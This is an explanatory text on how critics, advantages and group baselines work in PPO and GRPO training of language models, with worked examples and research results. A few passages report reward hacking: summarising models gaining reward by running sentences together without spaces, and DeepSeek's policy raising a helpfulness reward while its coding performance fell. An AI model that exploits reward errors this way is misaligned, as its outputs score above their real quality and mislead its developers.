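Liu and colleagues built their text search around a critic that developers normally discard after training. During training, that critic affects how strongly PPO reinforces each token the language model writes. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, using PPO with a critic. The setup has the same parts as the pole-balancer, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action.

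### One update on a four-token answer

PPO training repeats the same loop many times:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. A reward model or an automatic checker scores each finished answer.
3. The critic estimates the value of the text at every token.
4. The training program turns the scores and estimates into advantages for the policy and targets for the critic.
5. Both networks update, and the changed policy writes the next batch.

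Suppose the prompt asks for 7 × 8 and the model writes "That makes 56" as three tokens, one per word, followed by a fourth that ends the answer. A checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The discount factor is 1, as in nearly all training of this kind. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that the reward rates the answer as a whole, so there is no good reason to discount it for the earlier tokens. The table uses generalized advantage estimation with $\lambda = 0.95$.

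| Token | Estimate before it | Reward | TD error | Advantage | Critic's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.352 | 0.952 |
| makes | 0.6 | 0 | -0.1 | 0.370 | 0.970 |
| 56 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.4 | 0.495 | 0.995 |
| (end) | 0.9 | 1 | +0.1 | 0.100 | 1.000 |

Writing "56" raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.9, a TD error of +0.4. The end token brings a reward of 1, compared with the critic's estimate of 0.9, so its TD error is +0.1. The advantage of "56" is therefore 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.495. "Makes" lowers the estimate by 0.1 but still gets a positive advantage because the later TD errors are positive. At $\lambda = 0$ its advantage would be -0.1, and the update would make it less probable.

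The policy's update makes all four tokens more probable in this context, "56" most of all. The critic's estimates move towards the targets in the last column, where each target is the old estimate plus the advantage. If the model had written "54" instead of "56", and the estimate had dropped to 0.1 before a reward of 0, that token's advantage would have been -0.495.

Many developers also subtract a small penalty at each token for drifting away from the model they started with. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, define the full reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

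$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If the policy now gives "56" a probability of 0.6 and the starting model gave it 0.4, then with $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty is 0.05 × log 1.5, or about 0.02. This KL penalty keeps the policy's answers varied and close to the kind of text that the reward model learned to score. The critic then has to predict the final score minus the penalties still to come.

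### Policy, reward model and critic

The three networks are easy to mix up because all of them may start from the same pretrained language model and two of them output a single number.

| | What it outputs | What happens to it during PPO | What happens to it at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Probabilities for the next token | Learns from advantages | Writes the answers users see |
| Reward model | A score for a finished answer | Stays fixed | Isn't needed to write answers, though developers can still use it to rate them |
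| Critic | An estimate of the return from unfinished text | Learns from returns | Isn't needed, and developers usually discard it |

When a program checks the answers, there may be no reward model at all, but PPO still trains a critic.

Developers make a critic by replacing the layer of a language model that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes InstructGPT, reports using a 6-billion-parameter critic for policies of every size, including one with 175 billion parameters. The critic started as a copy of the 6-billion-parameter reward model. OpenAI also tried 175-billion-parameter reward models, but their training was less stable, which made them worse starting points for a critic, and using a reward model and critic of that size would have required far more compute.

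### Why the critic usually has its own network

The CoinRun agent's critic shared a trunk with its policy, as did the critic in OpenAI's first experiments on language models from human feedback, in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks for the critic and the policy. A shared critic's early errors are large, and correcting them can partly destroy what the policy learned in pretraining. CoinRun's network started from random weights, so it had no pretraining to damage. In Stiennon and colleagues' comparison of the two designs on summarising Reddit posts, separate networks reached clearly higher reward.

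Because the critic was a separate network, they could also start it from the reward model. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reconstructs the same summarising system, recommends this because it gives the policy better updates early in training and reduces unwanted drift. By the end of training, the critic works like a reward model that scores every token. According to Lambert, other developers start the critic from the model they are about to train, with a new output layer, and the choice of starting model can affect results a great deal.

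A separate critic for a model with 7 billion parameters roughly doubles PPO's memory use. It takes 112 gigabytes, including the data its optimiser needs.

Keeping the critic separate from the policy also limits how it could lead a language model to adopt reward as a goal. A critic initialized from the reward model contains much of what that model learned about human preferences, but the policy shares none of the critic's weights. The policy learns from the critic only through the advantages, which are one number per token. If the policy and critic shared a trunk, as in the CoinRun agent, training the critic would also directly change weights that the policy uses.

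### Checking the critic against fresh answers

Researchers can have a language model continue the same unfinished answer hundreds of times, whereas most games and robot tasks are hard to replay from the middle of an attempt. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) used such continuations in *VinePPO* to measure how accurate a PPO critic is. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. At each step of a solution, they generated 256 continuations and took the share that succeeded as the true value, with a standard error of at most about 3 percentage points.

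Kazemnejad and colleagues counted the critic's estimate as correct if it fell within 0.05 of the true value. Its accuracy rose from a low level to about 65% during training. The critic often gave high estimates to steps from which the model almost never succeeded, and low estimates to promising ones. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. The researchers suspect that the critic had memorised typical openings and couldn't generalise to the later steps, which vary more.

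The VinePPO paper compared the critic with its own method, which drops the critic and averages the results of nine continuations from each step. VinePPO's estimates were correct 70% to 90% of the time. The 0.05 threshold lowers this score at steps where success is about as likely as failure. An average of nine results can be 4/9 or 5/9 but nothing in between, and both are more than 0.05 away from 0.5, so the estimate can never count as correct when the true value is 0.5. Most of the correct estimates must come from steps where nearly every continuation succeeds or nearly every one fails.

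A ranking test avoids that problem. The researchers sampled five possible next steps from one point in a solution and checked whether each method gave its highest estimate to the step with the highest true value. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The critic stayed near that level for most of training and improved only slightly, while averages over nine continuations identified the best step much more often.

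By the usual measure, this critic looked well trained. Its explained variance, the share of variation in returns that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the tasks. A critic can score that well just by recognising which problems are easy. Suppose the model solves half the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that outputs 0.95 at every step of an easy problem and 0.05 at every step of a hard one explains 81% of the variation in results, but it can't rank any two steps of the same solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps hardly change the chance of success, so there is often little difference for a critic to detect.

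Replacing the critic improved the policy as well. VinePPO used the same settings as PPO except for the value estimates, and it solved more test problems with both models tested. Generating the extra continuations made each round take up to twice as long for the 7-billion-parameter model, but VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy with 2.8 times fewer updates and in about two-thirds of the time. This is good evidence that the critic's errors were limiting PPO's performance, at least on mathematics problems with models of this size.

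### Long answers and a biased start

Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before giving an answer, and in early 2025 plain PPO often failed to train them. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). A checker gave 1 for a correct final answer and -1 for a wrong one. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell, although the reward did not depend on length. The researchers traced the failure to two faults in the critic.

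One problem comes from starting the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model learns to score only finished answers, and it tends to give lower scores the less complete the text is. When used as a critic, it therefore treats each new token as an improvement.

Suppose the model solves half its problems, so that the correct estimate is 0 throughout, but the critic outputs -0.6, -0.4, -0.2 and 0 before the four tokens of an answer. Averaged over right and wrong answers, the four TD errors are +0.2, +0.2, +0.2 and 0. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantages are 0.57, 0.39, 0.20 and 0. Training therefore strongly reinforces the opening tokens even though the answers are no better than usual. Yuan and colleagues measured this bias towards early tokens in their runs and attribute the collapse in length to it.

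The other fault comes from $\lambda$. When the critic's targets use $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight on the final reward shrinks by 5% for each token further back from the end. In the summarising system, where answers had at most 53 tokens, the first token of the longest answers still received about 7% of the reward. With 1,000 tokens it receives almost none, so the early targets consist almost entirely of the critic's own later estimates. *VAPO* (2025) repeats this diagnosis and adds that such a critic can't serve as a reliable baseline.

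Yuan and colleagues corrected both faults. They first trained the critic on answers from a fixed policy until its predictions were good. During PPO, they used $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets, so that every token's target was the actual result, and kept a lower $\lambda$ for the policy. With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, the model solved 41.9% of AIME problems on a single try, compared with 5.6% for plain PPO and 35.8% for GRPO, which has no critic. With twice that limit, it solved 48.8% and GRPO solved 38.9%. GRPO was slightly ahead on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, so the gain may depend on training mostly on math problems.

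Accuracy also depended on the policy's own $\lambda$. It rose from 29.4% at $\lambda = 1$, where the critic is only a baseline, to 41.9% at 0.99, where the critic's intermediate estimates count a little. Yuan and colleagues attribute the gain to less noisy updates. They didn't compare their critic with fresh continuations, so the result doesn't establish that it could rank steps any better than the critic in the *VinePPO* test.

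### Does a lagging estimate reinforce one answer too much?

A critic can also be wrong because the policy has changed since the critic was last updated. Turner and Einhorn (2023) argue in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* that this can make PPO reinforce the same answer repeatedly. In their example, the model can complete the prompt "We had a" with "wedding" for a reward of 1 or "party" for 0.5. The critic learns so fast that its estimate always equals the last reward. After each try, the completion's score, from which the policy computes the completion's probability, changes by the advantage.

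| Completion tried | Advantage | New estimate | Probability of "wedding" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 | 50% |
| wedding | +1 | 1 | 73% |
| party | -0.5 | 0.5 | 82% |
| wedding | +0.5 | 1 | 88% |

Every "party" pulls the estimate back down, so the next "wedding" looks like a pleasant surprise again. The policy ends up writing "wedding" practically every time, although the reward for it never changes and "party" is worth half as much. Turner wants one kind of event to produce only a limited amount of learning. He proposes replacing the value of the situation with the value of the completion actually chosen:

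$$A^*(s,a) = r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a).$$

Once $Q$ has learned that "wedding" earns a reward of 1, writing the word produces no further update. The scores settle at 1 and 0.5, so "wedding" has a probability of about 62%.

One commenter replied that the oscillation comes from the critic's learning rate and isn't what narrows the policy. The mathematics supports this. Turner's simplified rule changes only the score of the completion that the model tried, whereas a true policy gradient also moves the other score in the opposite direction. If $p$ is the probability of "wedding", $b$ is any baseline that doesn't depend on the current choice and the learning rate is 1, the gap between the two scores changes on average by

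$$2p(1-p)(1-b) - 2p(1-p)(0.5-b) = p(1-p).$$

The baseline cancels out, as in the proof for the pole-balancer. The gap keeps growing whether the critic lags, is exactly right or is absent, because always writing "wedding" earns the most reward. Turner himself notes that plain policy-gradient methods also allow unlimited reinforcement. The narrowing comes from maximising reward, though a lagging critic makes the updates noisier, which could make the policy settle on one answer before it has sampled a better one.

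The KL penalty limits how far the odds can shift. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the starting odds of "wedding" against "party" by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, that is a factor of about 22,000, so the policy would still hardly ever write "party". Turner's rule gives a factor of 1.65, the same as a penalty with $\beta = 1$.

Einhorn tested the rule on a tiny transformer that could output only "cooperate" or "defect". It played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, and the best strategy was to alternate. With PPO, the network soon alternated almost every time. With Turner's rule, it alternated most of the time at first and then drifted towards a more even mixture over 10,000 rounds of training. Results varied between trials and depended on details of the set-up. Turner and Einhorn thought the network might be converging on equal probabilities, which would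 mean the rule was making it lose what it had learned from the rewards. They also hoped to compare the methods on pretrained language models playing a text adventure, but the models never learned the game. Turner has since come to think that human-feedback training contributes less to repetitiveness in language models than he had believed.

### The five questions for a PPO-trained language model

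A reward model or a checker computes the reward, usually with a KL penalty subtracted. The policy can't change the reward model or the checker, but it can learn to write answers that score higher than their quality justifies.

The critic predicts the score the finished answer will get if the current policy writes the rest, minus any later penalties. In practice, it may predict mainly how hard the problem is.

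During training, the critic's estimates affect the policy through the advantages computed from them. The critic's own training targets also include its later estimates, unless the $\lambda$ used for those targets is 1. The trained model writes answers without the estimates unless a developer adds a search that uses them, like the one Liu and colleagues built.

When the critic's estimate diverged from the reward in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the policy at first followed the estimate. Because the critic overestimated progress through the opening tokens, the policy wrote ever shorter answers, which earned less reward. Bootstrapping had passed the critic's error on to a policy that had no access to the estimate, as it did with the pole-balancer's mislabelled box.

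*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reports that two small summarising models reached unusually high reward partly by running whole sentences together without spaces, but a GPT model acting as judge rated their summaries above the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. PPO had reinforced the unspaced style directly, so the models could have acquired it as a habit without representing the reward model or its score.

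## GRPO and training without a critic

A PPO critic can use as much memory as the language model it helps train, and the critic that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested could hardly distinguish a promising next step from a poor one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses no critic. The policy generates several answers to each question, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

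Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They objected to the memory and compute that a second large network requires, and thought it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token when the reward model scores only the end of an answer. With 64 sampled answers to each question, GRPO raised the model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%.

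### Eight answers to one question

If the $G$ answers in a group receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the policy answers a question eight times, and a checker scores the two correct answers 1 and the six wrong ones 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if "That makes 56" is correct, all four of its tokens get +1.73, whereas the PPO critic in the earlier example gave them advantages ranging from 0.100 to 0.495. The policy update then uses PPO's clipped objective.

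| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | -0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | -0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | -1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | -2.65 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives very hard and very easy questions more relative weight. The division raises the average size of an advantage from 0.5 to 1 when half the answers to a question are correct, and from 0.22 to 0.66 when one in eight is. *Dr. GRPO*, a variant described in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removes the division to reduce this bias.

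Shao and colleagues also average the loss over each answer's tokens, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth as much correction per token as a wrong answer of 100. DAPO, a related ByteDance system summarised in *APPO* (2026), computes the loss over individual tokens instead.

If all eight answers are wrong, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0, and the formula gives 0/0. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage 0. The same happens when all eight answers are correct. The policy learns nothing about the question from such a group, although a KL penalty, if used, can still change the weights. If the policy solves a question 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, compared with about 4% of groups of 64. The version of DAPO in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one correct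 and one incorrect answer.

### What is gone and what remains

GRPO uses an estimate of expected reward, although it doesn't train a network to predict return. The 0.25 in the example is an estimate of the chance that the current policy will answer this question correctly, which is the value of the prompt. The training program computes this average outside the model, from finished answers, and uses it only for that update. The average does not estimate the value of a half-written answer.

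The group baseline is also a rough estimate. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) considers a question that the policy solves half the time. If the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other answers in its group, the typical error is 0.19 in a group of eight and 0.13 in a group of sixteen. The paper describes this baseline as a value function that needs no training.

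GRPO's baseline is the group's average reward, which includes the reward of the answer being scored. This breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action, but it does little harm because it makes the update smaller without changing its direction. For example, if two of eight answers are correct and rewards are 1 or 0, leaving out a correct answer's own reward would give a baseline of 1/7 and an advantage of 0.857. GRPO's advantage before dividing by the standard deviation is 0.75, exactly seven-eighths as large. The ratio is the same for wrong answers.

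The policy never receives the group average as an input. It may still represent its chances of success in its internal activity, where Choi and colleagues found their baseline, but GRPO has no term that directly trains it to do so.

### DeepSeek-R1

GRPO became widely known through a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. The developers trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a pretrained model. At each step it wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Fixed rules rewarded correct final answers and the required format, with a compiler and test cases checking the code. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers grew much longer, although the rules did not reward length. R1 went through further training stages, which included imitating selected answers and using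 reward models for helpfulness and safety.

DeepSeek's developers doubted that a critic could predict the final result of a long answer from its opening, because a reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier. They compared PPO and GRPO on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$ but came close to it at $\lambda = 1$.

At $\lambda = 1$, PPO's critic is only a baseline, so a near tie is not surprising. The comparison supports GRPO mainly as a method that needs fewer resources and less tuning. The developers also note that PPO's per-token KL penalty accumulates over a long answer and may discourage length, whereas GRPO puts the penalty directly into the loss.

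### Memory, waiting and credit

GRPO saves the memory and computation that a critic would use, but it needs several answers to each question. Each training step for R1-Zero used 512 answers to 32 questions, while a method with a critic could use 512 answers to 512 different questions.

Groups are a bigger problem for agents, which may take hundreds of turns with software tools on one task. In a *PEARL* (2026) experiment with an 8-billion-parameter coding agent, generating attempts took 81.8% of the running time, even with four times as many processors for generation as for training. A group is incomplete until its slowest attempt ends. Asynchronous training reduces the idle time by updating the policy while other attempts are still running. But by the time the slowest attempt finishes, the policy may have changed a lot since it generated the others in the group.

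GRPO also doesn't assign credit to individual steps. If a wrong answer contains nine good steps and one mistake, the update makes all ten less likely. *A Brief Overview* (2026) calls it extremely difficult to assign credit to particular tokens this way. Over many answers, good steps should appear more often in correct ones, so the problem is mostly noise. A critic could credit good and bad steps differently within a single answer, if it can tell them apart.

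Shao and colleagues also tried a version of GRPO with a reward model that scores each reasoning step. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point on. This gives different credit to different steps without a critic, but it requires a reward model that can judge unfinished reasoning.

### Better-trained critics

By 2025, some developers thought the trouble lay in how people trained critics. ByteDance's researchers argue in *VAPO* that a good critic can assign finer credit, reduce noise and apply what it learns from one question to others. They kept Yuan and colleagues' two repairs, which were to train the critic before the policy and to use $\lambda = 1$ for its targets. They also made the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the answer's length $l$:

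$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}.$$

This gives 0.98 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.998 for a 10,000-token answer, so each advantage draws on TD errors from about the next 5% of the answer.

VAPO scored 60 on AIME 2024 with a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 50 for DAPO, 47 for GRPO and 5 for plain PPO. It scored 11 without the critic's early training and 33 without the $\lambda = 1$ targets, so a badly trained critic was much worse than no critic. Part of the ten-point lead over DAPO came from training the policy to imitate its own correct answers, not from the critic. Without that training, VAPO scored 54. VAPO still sampled 16 answers per question, and its score fell to 55 when the researchers sampled one answer each for more questions.

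*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAO, a method that trains on a single attempt per task and uses each attempt as soon as it finishes. The critic gets two updates for every policy update, and its attention layers stay frozen because training them made the critic unstable. The TD error skips over text returned by a tool, going from the model's last token before that text to its first token after it.

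SAO outscored GRPO on all five benchmarks with a 30-billion-parameter model, even when GRPO used the same rule for ignoring tokens whose probabilities had changed too much. It scored 97.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 93.5% for GRPO, and 29.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 27.0%. The lead became clear only after about 400 training steps. Replacing SAO's critic with the average of each question's last eight rewards cut the AIME score to 79.8%.

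In another test, Hou and colleagues changed which writing style earned reward partway through training. The policy adapted faster with the critic than with a running average of the last 128 rewards, which reflected the old preference for a while after the change.

### Critics that can see the solution

Only the policy has to work without the solution, so a critic can use information that the policy lacks. Venkatraman and colleagues gave the critic the completed grid for Sudoku puzzles, which the policy solved one cell per turn. In a task about predicting programs' inputs and outputs, they gave the critic the other three answers in the group and their rewards.

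With $\lambda = 1$, the critic served only as a baseline. A completed grid doesn't depend on which token the policy writes next, so giving it to the critic can make updates less noisy without changing their average. The current answer's final reward does depend on those tokens, so the critic could not use it.

The better-informed critics produced the highest training reward in all four settings. Their largest gain over an ordinary critic was in Sudoku, where an ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to judge a half-filled grid. The ordinary critic did worse than the group average in Sudoku and slightly worse in the program task, but better on a mixture of short reasoning problems.

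An ordinary critic can be unreliable, especially early in training when it has seen little data. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore also proposed TETHER, a baseline that mixes the critic's estimate with the group average:

$$b = (1 - \rho)\,\bar{r}_{\text{others}} + \rho\,V.$$

Here $\bar{r}_{\text{others}}$ is the average reward of the other answers and $V$ is the critic's estimate at the current token. The weight $\rho$ starts at 0. After each batch, the program computes the weight that would have best predicted the rewards and moves $\rho$ towards it for the next batch. If the other answers average 0.25, the critic's estimate is 0.65 and $\rho$ is 0.5, the baseline is 0.45. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. It beat the group average on two tasks, matched it on one and did worse on Sudoku.

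These experiments used 4-billion-parameter models and two or three runs per setting. The comparisons with the group average also didn't match total compute, which favours the critics.

Venkatraman and colleagues found that lowering the policy's $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.999888 clearly improved training for answers of up to 8,192 tokens. At that setting, the first token of the longest answers still receives about 40% of the final reward signal. DeepSeek's comparison of 0.95 with 1 would have missed this narrow range just below 1, which is another reason to doubt earlier comparisons.

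### Adding up the evidence for success

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested how well a PPO critic detects whether a stretch of reasoning has made success more or less likely. They estimated the true change in the chance of success by generating 128 continuations from each of several points in an answer. The critic got the direction right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than chance. In one solution, a false claim cut the chance of success estimated from the continuations by 99 percentage points, while the critic's estimate rose by 4.

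Their method, TPPO, changes how the critic builds its estimate. When the reward is 1 or 0, the value is the probability of success. By Bayes' rule, writing token $a_t$ changes it as follows:

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1 - V(s_{t+1})} - \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1 - V(s_t)} = \log\frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}.$$

In the earlier example, writing "56" raised the estimated chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9, which moved the odds from 1 to 9. That would be right if "56" were nine times as probable at that point in answers that end correctly as in answers that don't. Each token multiplies the odds by a ratio like this, so the logarithms of the ratios add up. TPPO's critic therefore outputs one number per token, sums the numbers so far and converts the total into a probability, whereas an ordinary critic makes a separate estimate at each token. TPPO trains on the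 same final results as PPO and needs no extra answers.

The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, after training with eight answers per question.

| Starting model | PPO | GRPO | VAPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.6% | 35.4% | 32.0% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.5% | 38.5% | 37.6% | 45.9% |

TPPO scored 7.0 and 8.4 points higher than PPO. The larger model reached 44.9% with only one answer sampled per question, so TPPO lost little by not sampling repeatedly.

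The reason TPPO worked so well is less clear. With the policy held fixed, its critic got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. That improvement is small compared with the eight-point gain in accuracy. The advantages improved more, and during most of training their signs agreed with the reference values 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did. Better estimates of the overall chance of success may therefore have mattered more than better tracking of single steps.

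VAPO performed worse than GRPO in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the reverse of ByteDance's result. They used smaller models and limited training answers to 8,192 tokens. Either difference might have contributed to the reversal, as might the amount of tuning each method received.

### What open recipes use

Most published recipes for open models still leave out the critic. Most of the attempts to reproduce R1 listed in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) use GRPO, and Yuan and colleagues' repaired PPO is one of the few exceptions. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, a survey by Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), treats GRPO as the turning point for training reasoning models. Newer projects such as *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), which trains an agent for online research, also use GRPO.

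GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters, is the main exception among large open models. Its developers used SAO, and therefore a critic, in its agent training. *Li²SAO* (2026) extends SAO by combining group comparisons with a critic. Critics seem to be returning first in agent training, where waiting for a whole group wastes the most time.

### The five questions for a GRPO-trained model

As in PPO, a checker, a set of rules or a reward model computes the reward outside the policy. The group's average reward estimates the reward that the current policy can expect on one question. The training program uses this estimate only to compute advantages. Nothing uses it when the finished model writes an answer, and there is no value head to keep or remove after training.

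The group average can differ from the true expected reward by chance, but the error shifts the advantages of all the group's answers together, so correct answers still rank above wrong ones. GRPO never substitutes this average for later reward, so errors in it can't train the policy to steer towards overrated text, as a critic's errors did in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

A policy trained without a critic can still learn to exploit errors in the reward. When DeepSeek trained with its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. The policy may have learned the high-scoring answers as habits, though, rather than by seeking reward.

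## Value estimates found inside language models that have no critic

A model trained with GRPO has no value head, but its internal activity may still contain information about how likely it is to succeed. Researchers look for this information by training a probe, a small predictor that takes the network's internal activity as input. Unlike the CoinRun agent's value head, which sent its prediction errors back into the shared trunk and altered features that the policy used, a probe leaves the network unchanged, so training it can't add value information to the model.

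### Predicting success before the answer

When a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value of a question is the chance that the model will answer it correctly. Researchers were already predicting that chance from inside language models before GRPO existed. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) added an output to a language model and trained it to predict whether the model could answer a question. They called this output a value head, although it played no part in reinforcement learning. It predicted success well and partly generalized to new kinds of questions, but on those its probabilities no longer matched how often the model was right. Its predictions rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a hint.

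In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado and colleagues (2025) used a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a layer, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They applied it to the layer's activity after the model had processed the question but before it wrote anything. A probe trained on trivia questions also predicted success on other factual questions, and did so better than the model's stated confidence, but it did poorly on mathematics.

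### Thirty-six numbers out of 3,584

These probes use a whole layer, so they don't show which part of the layer holds the information. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) tries to locate it more precisely. Its probe is a small network with 1,024 hidden units that takes one layer's activity at each token and outputs a value estimate. The probe learns from TD errors, as the pole-balancer's critic did.

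Xu and colleagues then ranked the probe's inputs. Each input is one number from the layer's output, which they call a neuron. An input's score is the sum of the absolute values of the weights that connect it to the hidden units, so an input with weights of 0.5, -0.4 and 0.1 would score 1.0. They removed the lowest-scoring inputs first and checked how well the probe still worked.

A probe that estimates value from a layer's activations worked about as well with 1% of its inputs as with all of them. In a layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, which outputs 3,584 numbers, 1% is about 36. Xu and colleagues call these inputs value neurons, and found them in models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks.

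The estimates are only moderately good. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen solved problem above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Before the model had written anything, the value neurons averaged 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks. A linear probe like Cencerrado's averaged 0.60, the model's stated confidence 0.52, and the length of the question 0.62. In the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length predicted success better than the value neurons did on both benchmarks. The comparison favours the value neurons a little, because it uses whichever level of pruning worked best. If 80% of MATH500's 500 problems go to training the probe, 100 remain for testing, and an AUC near 0.7 then has a standard error of about 0.05.

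At the end of an answer, when the model's activity reflects the whole solution, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

### Switching the neurons off

To test whether the model's performance depends on these neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% in a single layer to zero and ran the model on MATH500. The model, Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, normally solves 75.2% of the problems. They also zeroed the same share of neurons chosen in other ways. One control set came from a probe trained to predict the next token, and another from Wanda, which combines the size of weights with the size of the activity passing through them.

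| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% |

Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 also cut accuracy from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 82.2% to 66.2% on ARC, a set of science questions. Factual recall changed little, with accuracy rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of questions and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may be specifically related to reward.

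Answer length could produce the same pattern. A solution to a mathematics problem can take hundreds of tokens and a factual answer only a few, so mild damage could ruin many solutions while barely affecting factual recall. If the damage gave each token a 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, about 39% of 500-token answers would be wrong, but only 0.5% of five-token answers.

Xu and colleagues name two other possible confounds. A probe trained on a different sample of answers might select different neurons, and the selected neurons might include some with unusually large activity. In many language models, a few numbers in each layer are far larger than the rest, and zeroing one of them can disrupt every later layer, whatever it represents. They tested four known kinds of unusual neuron or weight in layer 2. Zeroing the most harmful kind, called rogue dimensions, lowered the MATH500 score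 by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. That makes the activity explanation less likely for layer 2, but the largest loss came in layer 5, where they did not run these controls. They describe all the switching-off experiments as preliminary.

Even without these confounds, the result would be hard to interpret. When researchers removed the CoinRun agent's buzzsaw direction, the agent played worse because its policy and value head both relied on the same detector. Similarly, a neuron that responds to the type of problem would help a probe predict success and help the model solve the problem. Removing that neuron would hurt accuracy even if the model never estimated its chances of success.

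### A probe for surprise

Xu and colleagues' second probe predicts TD errors. They split each answer into paragraphs and had the model finish the answer several times from every paragraph break. They took the share of correct endings as the chance of success at that point. A paragraph's TD error is roughly the change in this chance, so a paragraph that raises it from 30% to 80% has a TD error of about +0.5. The probe learned to predict the TD error from the average activity during the paragraph, and again it needed few of its inputs. Xu and colleagues call these inputs dopamine neurons, after the brain cells whose firing resembles a TD error.

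In one example, the activity of a single neuron in layer 5 peaked when the model found the key step in a problem it had seemed likely to fail. In another, it dipped when the model made a mistake in a problem it had seemed likely to solve. But the rank correlation between predicted and measured TD errors was only 0.28 when averaged over all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, and this included only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points. When Kazemnejad and colleagues tested PPO's critic, they found that most steps change the chance of success far less.

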